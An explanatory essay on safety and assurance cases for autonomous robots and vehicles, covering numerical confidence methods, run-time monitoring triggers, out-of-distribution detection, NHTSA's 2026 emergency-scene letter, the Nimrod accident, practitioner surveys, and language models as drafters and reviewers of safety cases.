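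Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic both separate evidence against a claim from a lack of evidence. A reviewer who hasn't read the brake tests can assign everything to uncertainty instead of choosing a probability such as 50%. Suppose the reviewer's belief, disbelief and uncertainty are 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 for the scanner, and 0.95, 0.01 and 0.04 for the brakes. If the two bodies of evidence are independent, the belief that both work is 0.90 × 0.95, or 0.855. The disbelief is about 0.030 and the remaining 0.115 is uncertainty, which suggests that the reviewer should ask for more evidence before rejecting the robot.

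*An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Holloway, 2016) re-examined twelve such techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or close relatives of it, and one used weighted averages. Where they could, Graydon and Holloway reproduced the published examples and then changed them slightly to see whether the results remained plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the twelve. They could not test the other three this way, because two had no reproducible worked example and the third's example was unsuitable.

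Graydon and Holloway tested a technique that combined the evidence on 21 hazards into a score for a system's safety. When they made the evidence on one hazard almost worthless, the score fell only from 0.80 to 0.77, which still counted as acceptable under the technique. They then described 19 of the other hazards as a single hazard, without changing the system or the evidence, and the score fell to 0.08. In another technique, they cut the confidence that the list of hazards was complete from 99.9% to 0.1%. An almost certainly incomplete list is a cause for concern, but confidence in the system's safety fell only from 90% to 86%.

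The supporting evidence was also weak. One group had tested its technique on 31 master's students, but apparently used the same data to set up and judge the technique. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, 13 of whom agreed that its technique would lead to more accurate assessments. Graydon and Holloway didn't dispute the underlying mathematics, but they concluded that nobody had shown these uses of it to be reliable enough for deciding whether to put a critical system into service.

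These methods also need a lot of input. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, describe a recent one based on Dempster-Shafer theory. An analyst must supply two numbers for each node in the argument and two for each link between nodes. A tree-shaped case with 500 nodes has 499 links, so it would require 1,998 numbers (2 × 500 + 2 × 499). One of the Bayesian techniques that Graydon and Holloway reviewed needs nine probabilities and a table for every step of reasoning. If the 500 nodes included 150 such steps, it would need 1,350 probabilities and 150 tables.

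Finding good numbers is much harder than entering them. At two minutes each, an analyst could enter 1,998 numbers in under two weeks of full-time work. Suppose the top claim is true only if 350 independent claims at the bottom of the argument are all true. The chance that they are all true is about 70% if the analyst is 99.9% confident in each, but about 17% if the analyst is 99.5% confident. Few people could tell those two levels of confidence apart, and Graydon and Holloway found no trustworthy source for such figures.

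### The defence of quantification

People who favour these methods can reply that unaided judgement also goes wrong, and that a technique that gives odd results in extreme cases might still be better on average. Graydon and Holloway accept this possibility but want studies to show it. They are less sympathetic to the argument that assessors should use the techniques because they need some method. A numerical method that is no more accurate than a verbal one may be more dangerous, because "92%" looks like a measurement.

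A better defence is that a regulator has to approve or reject a robot with or without numbers, and words can be ambiguous. Two reviewers can both say they are "fairly confident" when one means 70% and the other 99%. Acceptance criteria are also often rates, so a team has to do a calculation to show that it meets them. Calculations can also show where more evidence would help. The pedestrian detector's score of 97.4% isn't very trustworthy as a prediction, but calculating it showed that the dusk images and the labels mattered more than the total number of tests. BMW's framework similarly uses sensitivity analysis to find which uncertainties contribute most to the estimated risk.

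This defence is strongest where the inputs are counts, such as missed pedestrians or kilometres driven, because other people can check them and repeat the tests. It is much weaker where the input is someone's feeling about a step in an argument. Graydon and Holloway suggest checking whether different people give the same argument similar scores, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system get similar scores, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. Until a technique has done well on such checks, a team could reasonably use it to look for weak parts of a case, but a regulator shouldn't approve a car on the basis of a 95% score for the top claim.

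## Keeping an assurance case valid after deployment

The evidence in an assurance case describes a system and its surroundings at the time of the tests, and both can change after release. The office delivery robot's case depends on a stopping distance of 0.55 metres. If the landlord replaces the carpet with polished tiles, on which the robot slows at only 1.2 metres per second squared, it will need about 0.72 metres to stop, and part of its safety case will be false even though the robot hasn't broken.

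An update can also make an assurance case invalid, for instance if a retrained detector no longer recognises people in dark coats. New situations appear too, such as a colleague starting to bring a dog to work. *Identifying Run-time Monitoring Requirements for Autonomous Systems through the Analysis of Safety Arguments* (Hawkins and Ryan Conmy, 2023) adds that some assumptions are wrong from the start and that this is discovered only in operation. SACE covers only work before deployment, so a team that uses it needs another method for these problems.

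### Living assurance cases

In a living (or dynamic) assurance case, the responsible organisation keeps comparing the claims with measurements from operation, and revises the case when the two no longer agree. Incident reporting, by contrast, records what has already gone wrong. For example, the US road safety agency, NHTSA, requires manufacturers to report crashes in which automated driving was engaged in the 30 seconds before the crash, according to Senator Markey's office. A crash report doesn't by itself identify which claim in a safety case was wrong, and a claim can be false for months before a crash occurs.

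Onboard monitoring has a different purpose, which is to prevent harm in the moment. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan et al., 2026) describes a car in which a simple, verifiable safety layer checks the learned software. If the learned software proposes an unsafe action, it must propose another, and if that is also unsafe, the safety layer substitutes its own. The safety layer could intervene 50 times a day without anyone questioning the claim that the learned software detects obstacles reliably. In a living case, someone would count the interventions and compare the total with the number predicted in the case.

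### From a claim to a trigger

Hawkins and Ryan Conmy want the team to prepare for this before deployment. The team asks what could foreseeably happen in operation to defeat each part of the safety argument. For each of these potential defeaters, the team decides what to monitor, how to judge the result, and what level will trigger a review. The table shows part of their example, an autonomous car's object detector.

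| Claim | What could defeat it | Trigger |
|---|---|---|
| The detector meets its safety requirement | It performs worse in service than in tests | Missed pedestrians per 1,000 miles exceed the test rate by 10% |
| The test cases cover the operating domain | The surroundings differ from those predicted | Camera images fall outside the range of the test images |
| The test vehicle represents the real one | Someone changes a sensor or processor | A report of the change |
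| The way the team developed the detector ensures that it can meet the requirement | The car is running different software | The version is not an approved one |

UL 4600, the American standard for autonomous products, uses a similar idea, the safety performance indicator. This is a measurement with a threshold, attached to a claim in the safety case. For example, the case might claim that the car stays at least two seconds behind the vehicle in front for 99.9% of its driving time, and the team would check that figure. If it drops to 99%, the claim is false even if nobody has been harmed. The average gap, with no threshold or claim attached, is only a statistic. Aviation has long used such indicators. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy add a systematic way to choose them, because they think existing approaches rely too much on engineering judgement or on whatever data is available.

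The first trigger in the table might work as follows, with made-up figures. The safety requirement allows 3 missed detections per 1,000 miles, because most misses don't lead to a collision (another sensor detects the person). The rate in testing was 2, so the trigger is 2.2. In one month, the fleet drives 200,000 miles and records 470 misses, a rate of 2.35. The detector still meets the requirement, but the case predicted only about 400 misses. Exceeding the trigger reopens the claim that the detector meets its safety requirement, and the team has to find out what has changed.

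The team finds that 90 of the misses were in one district, where the cars drove 20,000 miles. The rate there is 4.5 per 1,000 miles, well above the limit, compared with 2.1 elsewhere. The council recently dimmed the district's street lamps. The team stops the cars from driving there after dark, adds this restriction to the top level of the safety case, and continues monitoring. It can lift the restriction after retraining the detector and testing it on darker streets.

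Hawkins and Ryan Conmy would also let the team rebut the challenge, for example by showing that other sensors still compensate for the misses. They suggest that a lack of significant incidents could also support a rebuttal, but one month without incidents is weak evidence. With the German example's target of one collision per 3.85 million km, a fleet that collided at twice that rate would still have about an 85% chance of driving 200,000 miles without a collision.

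The trigger has to suit the size of the fleet. If the true miss rate hasn't changed, a fleet driving 200,000 miles a month will exceed the 10% margin by chance in about 2% of months. A pilot fleet driving 10,000 miles a month will average only 20 misses, and will have more than 22 in over a quarter of months. The team also needs a way to count the misses, since a camera's detections don't include the people it missed. Laser scanners or people reviewing recordings could supply the count, but it might still leave out anyone whom every sensor missed.

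### Operational claim points

Some claims depend on what people do after the developer hands over the system. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Operational Safety Arguments* (Fenn, Hawkins and Nicholson, 2024) proposes marking where these claims appear in the diagram with operational claim points. These resemble the assurance claim points in SACE, but each one leads to a separate argument about how people operate and maintain the system.

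In one example, opening an airliner's door deploys an emergency chute unless the crew has switched the door to manual. The designers can verify the mechanism, but its safety also depends on maintenance and on the crew remembering to make the switch. One operational claim point therefore leads to an argument about servicing, with an independent inspector and a review of the maintenance logs before each flight. Another leads to an argument about the crew's procedure, which they learn, rehearse in simulated training and have independently checked on every flight.

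For the office robot, a point attached to the braking trials could require the facilities manager to consult the team before changing the floor. The team would then hear about the tiles before the robot drove on them, without needing a sensor.

Some safety specialists consider safety cases unsuitable for operational decisions and prefer to give managers a list of barriers that each prevent a particular hazard. Fenn and colleagues reply that a manager who has only the list may not understand how each barrier contributes to safety. With operational claim points, the manager sees the relevant part of the case and can trace it back to the hazard. This seems a good compromise, though in 2024 they were still planning to evaluate it with designers and operators. They also had yet to work out how to check whether several operational measures could fail together, as could happen if the same tired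 supervisor does all the checks that are meant to be independent.

### Two research systems

A large case may have hundreds of claims that rely on documents edited by different teams, so researchers have tried to automate some of the upkeep. *ACCESS* (Wei, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a prototype tool that links an assurance case to the requirements, designs and analyses behind it. When an engineer changes one of these, the tool can identify which parts of the case are affected. It can also run a theorem prover to check mathematical evidence. The paper applies the method to an autonomous underwater vehicle, including a formal model of its safety controller.

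A prototype evaluates an assurance case against run-time data while the system operates. One case study by the tool's own developers can't establish whether it would save other teams work or find problems they would have missed. The proofs hold only for the model, so they could all still pass if barnacles made the real vehicle slower to turn.

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, propose a framework for assuring a system through design, operation and later changes. They apply it to a robot that measures radiation at four points in a nuclear storage facility. The robot slows down when radiation passes one threshold, and stops and waits to be retrieved when it passes a higher one. They used one program to check the logic of the safety controller across all 209 states of its model, and another to calculate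 probabilities, such as the chance that the robot enters a forbidden zone. They also built software that reruns the probability calculations whenever an engineer edits the list of properties to check, then regenerates the part of the argument that relies on them.

The operational part of Abeywickrama and colleagues' framework would set a minimum confidence for a claim, such as 0.95, and reopen the claim if confidence fell below it. After an update, engineers would sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, then decide which evidence to replace first according to its cost and its importance for safety. But the team implemented only the design part and left the rest for future work, so they haven't shown that the framework can keep a case valid in operation. The threshold would also require a trustworthy way to calculate confidence, and Graydon and Holloway didn't find one in their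 review.

*Towards Dynamic Safety Cases for Cobots* (Buysse, Tloul and colleagues, 2025), a paper on robots that work alongside people, also describes practical applications of dynamic safety cases as scarce.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A learned component may become unreliable when its surroundings no longer resemble its training data. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a car built for Europe that encounters a Chinese road sign. Out-of-distribution detection software looks for such differences. One common method summarises each image as a list of numbers and flags the image if its list is too far from those of the training images.

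When an assurance case is kept up to date during operation, a trend in flagged images often matters more than a single image, because a steady rise suggests that the operating domain has changed. One strange image might be a reason to slow down. The change in domain can be as sudden as a lighting failure in a warehouse or as slow as the growth of the plants around a farm robot.

Software that flags unfamiliar inputs can flag harmless ones. A robot trained in buildings with white ceilings may raise an alarm under a black one, even though the colour doesn't affect whether it avoids people. It is more worrying that the software may miss an unfamiliar object because it has the same shape or texture as a familiar one. The robot's main model can also fail on images that closely resemble its training data. A month without alarms is therefore weak evidence that the robot perceives its surroundings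 correctly.

Even an accurate detector of unfamiliar images can raise mostly false alarms when such images are rare. Suppose it correctly classifies 99% of familiar images and 99% of unfamiliar ones, and 1 image in 10,000 is unfamiliar. In a million images, it flags 99 of the 100 unfamiliar ones and raises 9,999 false alarms. At ten images per second, that is about one false alarm every ten seconds. Hodge and colleagues add that the measured performance of these detectors depends heavily on which unfamiliar examples the testers choose, and that few standard tests exist outside image analysis.

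Detecting out-of-distribution inputs gives the team a reason to review a claim, such as the claim that the test cases cover the operating domain. To support a claim of safety, the team also has to show what the machine does after an alarm. For example, one SCSC objective is that the system tolerates inputs inconsistent with its training data, which requires more than detecting them.

### The July 2026 letter on emergency scenes

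On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to developers of driverless cars about "a clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency workers. Cars had driven into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to recognise flares, smoke and traffic cones. NHTSA called this a "functional insufficiency", which is the kind of danger ISO 21448 covers, and rejected the idea that emergency scenes are rare edge cases.

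The letter doesn't mention safety cases, but a developer with a living case should be able to trace the incidents to particular claims. These are some likely ones:

| What happened | Claim to reopen |
|---|---|
| Cars drove into emergency scenes | The team has identified and mitigated all hazardous scenarios |
| Cars failed to recognise flares, smoke or cones | The perception software detects everything it needs to in the operating domain |
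| Cars blocked ambulances and firefighters | Stopping is a safe response when the car is unsure |
| NHTSA found a pattern over several months | The company's monitoring finds problems and leads to their correction |

The claim about stopping may be the hardest to repair. Stopping usually protects a car's passengers, but a stopped car that blocks a fire engine could lead to a death in a burning building several streets away. The car's collision statistics wouldn't include that death, so the team would need another indicator, such as how often its cars delay an emergency vehicle by more than ten seconds.

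NHTSA's letter named no company. The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* suggests that the details point towards Waymo, which has the largest US robotaxi fleet. But every driverless developer whose case contains these claims has a reason to reopen them. Passing 20 emergency scenes without trouble doesn't remove that reason, because it shows only, at 95% confidence, that a company's cars fail at fewer than about 14% of such scenes.

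The letter also set no performance standard, and asked developers to present solutions at meetings that NHTSA would schedule by the end of July. According to Holland & Knight (2026), a bill introduced in Congress after the letter would require companies to answer an emergency hotline within 30 seconds and to comply within two minutes when told to keep cars out of an area. It would also give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards. The two time limits would make good indicators, and because meeting them depends partly on a company's staff, they would also suit operational claim points.

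### Technical, operational and regulatory monitoring

The safety researcher Simon Burton distinguishes three layers of monitoring: technical, operational and regulatory. For driverless cars, technical monitoring includes on-board checks that can trigger braking within a fraction of a second. Operational monitoring includes a company's review of fleet data over weeks or months. Hawkins and Ryan Conmy note that this data may have to come from fleet owners, garages, manufacturers and private owners, sometimes in several countries, so someone needs to be clearly responsible for collecting it.

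HORIBA MIRA's *AV Safety and Security Full Report* (2023) describes a regulatory phase in which data from vehicles in service is used to check the assumptions in their safety cases and identify where action is needed. The new United Nations rules also require manufacturers to monitor their vehicles after deployment. A regulator can notice patterns that individual companies miss. If five companies each record two cases of their cars blocking an ambulance, each company might attribute them to chance, while a regulator who sees all ten would be more likely to suspect a pattern. But this works only if the cars record such events and the companies report them.

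### How much to redo after an update

A developer that fixes the problem with emergency scenes will probably change its software and then have to decide how much of the safety case to redo. The number of changed lines of code is a poor guide, because changing one number, such as the detector's cut-off for reporting a person, could affect dozens of safety claims, while a new passenger entertainment system might add 100,000 lines without affecting any.

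After an update, it makes sense to trace the links from the changed part to the claims that depend on it, and redo those. If the update changes the operating domain, the machine's tasks or the acceptance criterion, the team should review the whole case, because most claims refer to at least one of these. A retrained detector falls between these two cases. Its safety requirements may still be right, but retraining can have side effects, so the team has to repeat the verification on every kind of image, not just emergency scenes, and include some new hidden images each time.

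Redoing more of the assurance case than a change requires also wastes effort and can delay fixes. Abeywickrama and colleagues cite research that found upkeep is largely manual and expensive, and that analyses tend to overestimate a change's impact. If every update takes three months to approve, cars with a known fault may stay on the road that long. The developer can restrict the cars in the meantime, for example by having them avoid streets near a reported fire.

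Small losses in performance can also add up over many updates. The shuttle in the town square has to detect people at least 7 metres ahead, and under heavy cloud it detects them at 9 metres. If each update shortened that distance by 1%, comparing each version with the previous one might never reveal a problem, but the 26th update would take the distance below 7 metres. The team should therefore test each new version against the original requirement, the results in the original case and the version it replaces.

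## Whether assurance methodologies work

A team can write a safety case, have it challenged and keep it up to date for years without learning whether this work made its machine any safer. To find out, researchers first have to decide what a successful methodology would achieve, and there are at least four possibilities.

| What "works" could mean | What a researcher might measure for office delivery robots |
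|---|---|
| Safer systems | Injuries per million deliveries, with and without the methodology |
| Better decisions | How often owners turn down dangerous robots and accept safe ones |
| Earlier discovery of flaws | How many faults the team finds before it buys the sensors |
| Clearer communication | Whether the facilities manager knows that new flooring could make the robot unsafe |

A methodology could succeed on one of these and fail on another. Suppose a safety case clearly shows that the robot's scanner can't detect glass, but the owner has already signed the contract and uses the robot anyway, and people get hurt. The methodology has exposed the flaw and communicated it clearly, but it hasn't prevented the injuries.

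A methodology could also reduce injuries for reasons unrelated to its contents. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, Graydon and Holloway report on a 2014 workshop about how to judge software safety standards. One suggestion was that a standard might work by being so hard to follow that it keeps incompetent developers out of the market. Another was that it lets certifiers refuse approval until the developer improves the design.

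Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill (2015) described twelve uses of assurance cases for NASA. In a second NASA-sponsored report, in 2017, they looked at what people claim for such cases. *Safety Cases* (Habli, Alexander and Hawkins, 2020) lists the seven claims they found:

- Assurance cases succeed where they are suitable.
- They cover more than conventional methods do alone.
- They make it clearer who is responsible for what.
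- They organise information better.
- They can deal with modern certification problems.
- They are an efficient route to certification.
- They are a practical way to show due diligence.

None of these directly states that systems with assurance cases hurt fewer people. The first is also hard to test, since anyone can explain a failure by calling the system unsuitable.

In *Towards Efficacy Hypotheses for Safety Cases*, Graydon (2020) proposed more testable claims, each naming a form of argument, its benefit, who benefits, and the alternative it improves on. For example, one claim might be that a GSN diagram helps an outside assessor find more hazards in a delivery robot than a table of hazards would. Habli and colleagues object that such claims leave out the type of system and its setting, which may matter more than the form of argument.

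### Why accident records can't settle the question

Serious accidents are too rare for researchers to test assurance methodologies by comparing accident rates. Suppose delivery robots without safety cases seriously injure someone once every 500 robot-years, and a safety case halves that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, researchers would need about 23,500 robot-years in each group, or 235 years with 100 robots per group.

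Even a large difference in safety between companies that write safety cases and those that don't might have another cause, because companies that choose to write them may be more careful in general. A regulator could avoid this problem by choosing at random which companies write one, but it would have to let the others sell robots without one. One company could instead be asked to assure the same robot twice, by different methods, but this would be expensive.

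Most of the evidence that assurance methodologies work is weaker than a controlled comparison would be. Habli and colleagues say that reports of large projects succeeding with safety cases are little more than detailed anecdotes. The published applications of SACE and AMLAS show that teams can apply the methods, but they also had no comparison group.

### The Nimrod safety case

The best-known failure is the fatal fire on an RAF Nimrod in 2006. It is also a single case, though an official review examined it in unusual depth. The aircraft had just refuelled in the air when fuel probably escaped and touched a very hot air duct.

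The aircraft type had a recent safety case, which should have identified this danger. BAE Systems wrote it, QinetiQ acted as independent adviser, and a Ministry of Defence project team accepted it. Charles Haddon-Cave's 2009 review found that the safety case was full of errors and missed the key dangers. Many of the people involved had assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for more than 30 years, so the safety case had become largely a paperwork exercise.

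The Nimrod safety case is strong evidence that a safety case can fail on three of the four meanings of "works". It didn't expose the flaw, it supported a bad decision to keep flying, and it gave people a false picture of the risk. It also shows that review by several organisations doesn't guarantee that a safety case is sound, because the reviewers can share a mistaken assumption.

The accident is weaker evidence that safety cases make systems more dangerous. The duct was there before anyone wrote the safety case, and the aircraft could have caught fire without one. The harm came from a missed chance to find the problem, and perhaps from the reassurance the document gave. One accident also cannot establish how often safety cases fail. Investigators study the cases behind disasters, but a case that led an engineer to move a hot pipe years earlier would probably attract no attention.

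Haddon-Cave recommended keeping safety cases but renaming them "risk cases", making them shorter, easier to understand and proportionate to the risk, and having people who knew the system write them. These are reasonable remedies for what went wrong, but they came from one investigation, and nobody had tested them.

### Leveson's criticism and the replies

Nancy Leveson, the MIT researcher who thinks certification should try to show that a system is unsafe, argued in 2011 that safety cases could do harm even if they cost nothing. The main danger is confirmation bias in a team whose job is to argue that its robot is safe. A polished argument may persuade others to stop looking for problems too.

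Critics also complain that teams write safety cases at the end of a project, when it is too late to change the design cheaply. Habli and colleagues think this is easy to reject as a general objection, because the researchers who developed modern safety cases in the 1990s wanted teams to write them alongside the design. But Habli and colleagues consider confirmation bias a credible risk that deserves attention.

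The reply about timing describes how teams should work, but many don't work that way. In *How Do Practitioners Perceive Assurance Cases in Safety-Critical Software Systems?*, Cheng, Goodrum and colleagues (2018) found that seven of the nine people they interviewed recommended starting the assurance case early and updating it often. Cheng and colleagues also remark that the literature often recommends integrating the case into development early, but people rarely do it. If late safety cases are common, Leveson's criticism applies to much of current practice, even if it doesn't apply to the method as intended.

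The usual answer to confirmation bias is to have people search for defeaters. This helps only if they search seriously and the organisation is willing to hear the results, which was the problem with the Nimrod. Another answer is that developers want approval under any form of assurance. A team following a list of rules can also choose the easiest tests and interpret the results favourably. But a safety case gives the team more choices, including which claims to make, which leaves more room for bias.

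Some critics would prefer detailed standards written for one type of product. That is a credible alternative for products like infusion pumps, which many companies make in similar ways. It is harder to adopt for driverless cars, because the committee writing the standard would first have to agree on the right tests.

### What practitioners report

The best evidence on how people use assurance cases comes from interviews. Diemert and colleagues invited 29 people, mostly from their own professional networks, and interviewed 19 of them in 2024 about how they gain confidence in a case. The participants averaged 16 years' experience in assurance, and nine had worked on assurance cases for cars. Two analysts classified the answers separately and then discussed their disagreements, which raised their agreement on detailed categories from 57% to 97%.

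All 19 participants had used some form of review. Twelve had used defeaters and nine had used checklists, often based on standards such as UL 4600. Only five described a review in which someone checked whether each step of the argument supported the next. That is surprisingly few, since a review of spelling and layout could easily miss a gap in the reasoning. One participant thought people relied too much on peer review.

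Thirteen participants had a negative opinion of numerical methods for calculating confidence. They worried, among other things, that the results were untrustworthy, that they couldn't choose sensible inputs, and that they would struggle to defend a figure such as 86% to a regulator. These worries are consistent with Graydon and Holloway's re-examination of such methods, which found implausible results. But 11 of the 13 knew about the methods without having used them on a real system. Only two participants had used one, of whom one was positive and the other's opinion was unclear. The interviews are therefore better evidence of why people avoid these methods than of how well the methods work.

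Only six participants said they had used the results of a confidence assessment to help decide whether to deploy a system, while 14 said they had used them to communicate with other people. This suggests that assessments often matter less to deployment decisions than their inventors hope. But the question was open-ended, so some of the 13 who didn't mention deployment may have used the results that way without thinking to say so.

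The most common barrier to confidence assessment was extra work, which 13 participants mentioned, followed by inadequate guidance (12) and difficulty interpreting results (10). Nine said that two assessors could reach different conclusions, and seven mentioned a poor safety culture, in which people avoid an assessment because they may not like the answer. Even so, 17 had seen confidence assessment help a project, and 16 thought it should be mandatory or at least recommended. Three had also seen it do harm on particular projects.

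One participant's account is probably the study's best evidence that looking for defeaters, or reasons to doubt a safety case, helps find flaws earlier. The participant's company had written a safety case for each release of its product. When it first searched systematically for defeaters, it found about 25 problems that it had never noticed, and about 12 of them were hard to fix. The earlier safety cases had missed all of these problems, which casts some doubt on their value. However, this is one person's recollection, and the team might have found some of the same problems by spending the time on more tests.

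Diemert and colleagues compared their results with those of five earlier studies by Törner and Öhman; Nair and colleagues; Doss and Kelly; Cheng and colleagues; and Almendra and colleagues.

| Study | Participants | Some of the findings |
|---|---|---|
| Törner and Öhman, 2008 | Interviews with 10 engineers at three Swedish car companies | They expected safety cases to help communication but add to their workload |
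| Nair and colleagues, 2012 | Questionnaire, 52 practitioners | Few used diagrams such as GSN, and many found it hard to judge how well evidence supported a claim |
| Doss and Kelly, 2016 | Questionnaire, 31 practitioners | Most wanted to re-evaluate the case regularly during development |
| Cheng and colleagues, 2018 | Interviews with 9 practitioners and researchers | The main benefits were communication and clearer thinking, and the main difficulties were size and change |
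| Almendra and colleagues, 2022 | Questionnaire, 31 practitioners and researchers | At least 84% said an important reason for writing cases was that a regulator or their own organisation wanted them |
| Diemert and colleagues, 2024 | Interviews with 19 practitioners | Everyone used review, and most disliked numerical confidence |

Of the 19 people interviewed in 2024, 17 had used a structured notation. Such notations seem to have become more popular, but the studies recruited different kinds of people, so nobody can calculate a trend from them. The complaint about extra work is more striking because it appears in both the first study and the last, 16 years apart.

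Cheng and colleagues also asked people to rate each benefit from 1 to 5. Communication and clearer thinking about safety each averaged 3.86, help with new kinds of system averaged 3.71, and ease of use averaged 3.14. These averages are consistent with seven respondents and totals of 27, 26 and 22 points. If so, the gap between the first two benefits and the third is one point from one person, so the ranking means little. The reasons people gave are more informative. For instance, an assessor at a US federal agency said that a clear structure made it easier to tell manufacturers exactly what was wrong.

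All these studies can show how people use assurance cases and where they get stuck, but they can't establish whether the cases were right. An engineer may sincerely feel more confident after a review that missed the glass doors. Diemert and colleagues also left out people who assure dangerous systems without assurance cases, so they couldn't compare the two groups.

### What an experiment could test

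An experiment could measure some of these things directly. Researchers who study source code inspections sometimes plant errors and count how many the inspectors find. They could do the same with a safety case for the office robot by leaving out a claim about glass doors, then giving the case to one group of reviewers as a GSN diagram and to another as prose.

Even this would need many reviewers. Suppose half of those with prose notice the missing claim, compared with 65% of those with the diagram. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference, the researchers would need about 170 people in each group, many more than took part in any of the studies above. Planting ten flaws would reduce the number, though not to a tenth, because a good reviewer is likely to find several of them.

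Graydon and Holloway point out that professionals are hard to recruit for experiments and that students, who are easier to find, may perform differently. Volunteers also have limited time, so an experiment can usually include only a small case. A person who finds a missing claim among 20 might not find one in the safety case for an air traffic control system, which can exceed 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 other documents. Graydon and Holloway suggest that companies could let employees take part in experiments during working hours, as they do for reviewing technical papers.

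An experiment of this kind could give fairly convincing evidence that one format helps reviewers find flaws. It wouldn't show whether the company would fix them, or what people had learned by writing the case, which may be the greater benefit.

### Standards as an unplanned experiment

The alternatives to safety cases don't have much better evidence. DO-178C, the aircraft software guidelines, has the best record. Rushby (2016) states that no aircraft incident had resulted from software that failed to implement its requirements, though several had resulted from faulty requirements. This makes sense because DO-178C is mainly about whether software meets its requirements. But in *Interpretation of Assurance Case Arguments*, Rushby adds that nobody really knows why DO-178C works, which makes it hard to predict what will happen as aircraft become more autonomous.

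Graydon and Holloway call the use of such standards an experiment, because companies build software to a standard and learn only later whether the software is safe. The experiment is unplanned because nobody has arranged to collect the data needed to judge the standard. They are not convinced that aviation's good record shows the standard works, because careful engineers might be responsible for both the record and the compliance. Some people at the 2014 workshop thought the best teams would keep building safe software if the standards disappeared.

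Some tests would be practical if companies shared their records. John McDermid proposed checking whether standards work better at higher integrity levels. If the most critical aircraft software had as many dangerous faults as less critical software, after allowing for size and complexity, the extra objectives and independent checks that DO-178C requires for it would be hard to defend. If it had fewer, the standard might be the reason, but so might the better engineers companies assign to critical software.

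Researchers could also ask 30 assessors to apply the same requirement to the same evidence. If half of them accept a robot's training data as "suitable" and half reject it, the requirement is too vague to produce consistent decisions. But agreement wouldn't prove that the requirement improves safety, because all 30 could accept the same bad data.

Companies may not want to release fault records that could help competitors or people suing them. Graydon and Holloway suggest that a trusted intermediary could collect the records and remove identifying details. This seems worth trying for driverless cars, where several companies face similar problems and regulators already collect some of the data.

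### A crisis of legitimacy

In 2020 Habli and colleagues warned that safety cases could face a crisis of legitimacy. Their argument is roughly as follows:

1. Safety cases take money and effort that a company could spend on other safety work.
2. To justify that cost, they need to do more good than the alternatives.
3. There is little rigorous evidence that they do, and there are credible alternatives.
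4. Researchers keep adding notations, tools and methods without testing whether these meet real needs.
5. If this continues, companies and regulators will have good reason to doubt the whole approach.

The warning carries some weight because one of its three authors, Richard Hawkins, is also the SACE manual's lead author.

Habli and colleagues acknowledge that the same question applies to most safety activities, and that weak evidence for safety cases isn't evidence that they are useless. There are also sensible reasons to expect safety cases to help. For example, a written assumption is easier to challenge than an unwritten one. The weak evidence therefore doesn't justify replacing safety cases with equally untested rules, but it does justify making more modest claims about them and being more reluctant to make a new method compulsory.

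Habli and colleagues want researchers to explain, step by step, how a safety case is supposed to improve safety, and then compare rival explanations. One explanation might be that writing the safety case makes engineers notice gaps and so change the design. Another might be that engineers write it after making all the important decisions, and managers then become overconfident. A researcher could sit in on a robot company's meetings for six months and record whether anyone changed the design because of the safety case. If nobody did, the second explanation would be more plausible, at least for that company.

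One proposed study of aircraft software would compare a GSN safety case, a detailed list of hazards and the usual DO-178C documents. Researchers would first use interviews, surveys and observation to find out whether engineers had become better at understanding and controlling the software's contribution to hazards. They would then count safety events caused by software over five years of operation. Counting events measures safety more directly, but five years may be too short to see many serious ones, so most of the conclusions would probably have to come from the interviews, surveys and observation.

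The sketch also addresses how detailed a safety case should be. It starts from the McDermid Square, a simple model in British defence guidance in which a less familiar problem or solution requires more extensive argument and evidence, and more independent checking. From this, Habli and colleagues predict that a clearer and more rigorous argument would make little difference for a conventional wheel-braking system on a piloted airliner, but would reduce safety events for software that taxis an uncrewed aircraft by itself. They add that too much rigour could backfire, because mathematical notation may make it harder for people to communicate and may hide doubts that are difficult to formalise.

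These predictions are plausible, and a study could prove them wrong. Until someone runs one, the advice to write more detailed cases for unfamiliar systems depends on engineering judgement.

### Language models as drafters and reviewers

Using language models to write large assurance cases is tempting because the work can take months. *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (Graydon and Lehman, 2025) cites a US Federal Aviation Administration roadmap which suggests that software could generate certification documents automatically. Graydon and Lehman investigated whether there was any science behind the "buzz". According to Parasoft, which sells software-testing tools, their report cautioned against using language models to draft safety cases. Parasoft thinks models can be useful for drafting if developers restrict them to sources that people can verify.

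In early trials, models have drafted plausible safety cases. One model wrote them for parts of an experimental German driverless vehicle, including its communication and control systems, after people had divided the vehicle into manageable parts and supplied the safety analyses. The drafts matched those analyses well, but the tests were limited in scope. Matching the analyses is also a modest standard, because they may be incomplete.

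Whether it is a good idea to have AI draft safety cases depends on why safety cases help. In a talk on using AI for this work, Bloomfield (2025) said that some people produce good assurance cases because they struggle, some produce good ones despite struggling, and some struggle and produce bad ones. A model that took over the writing could help the second and third groups, but might deprive the first of the thinking that made their cases good. Habli and colleagues (2020) had similarly suggested that the manual work people regard as a weakness might be what leads engineers to understand their system.

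For example, an engineer who has to write "The corridors contain only people, furniture and boxes" may walk down the corridor to check. A model can produce the same sentence in a second from the pattern and the project documents, and the engineer may approve it because it reads well.

Using a model to review a case is probably safer, provided that people still do their own review. Suppose a case has 600 steps, six of them faulty, and a model flags 80% of the faulty steps and 10% of the sound ones. It would flag about 64 steps, about five of them faulty. Checking those is much less work than checking all 600, and reviewers who instead checked 60 steps at random would have about an even chance of finding no faulty ones. But the model would miss about one faulty step, and the reduced work could tempt a company to stop checking the 536 unflagged steps.

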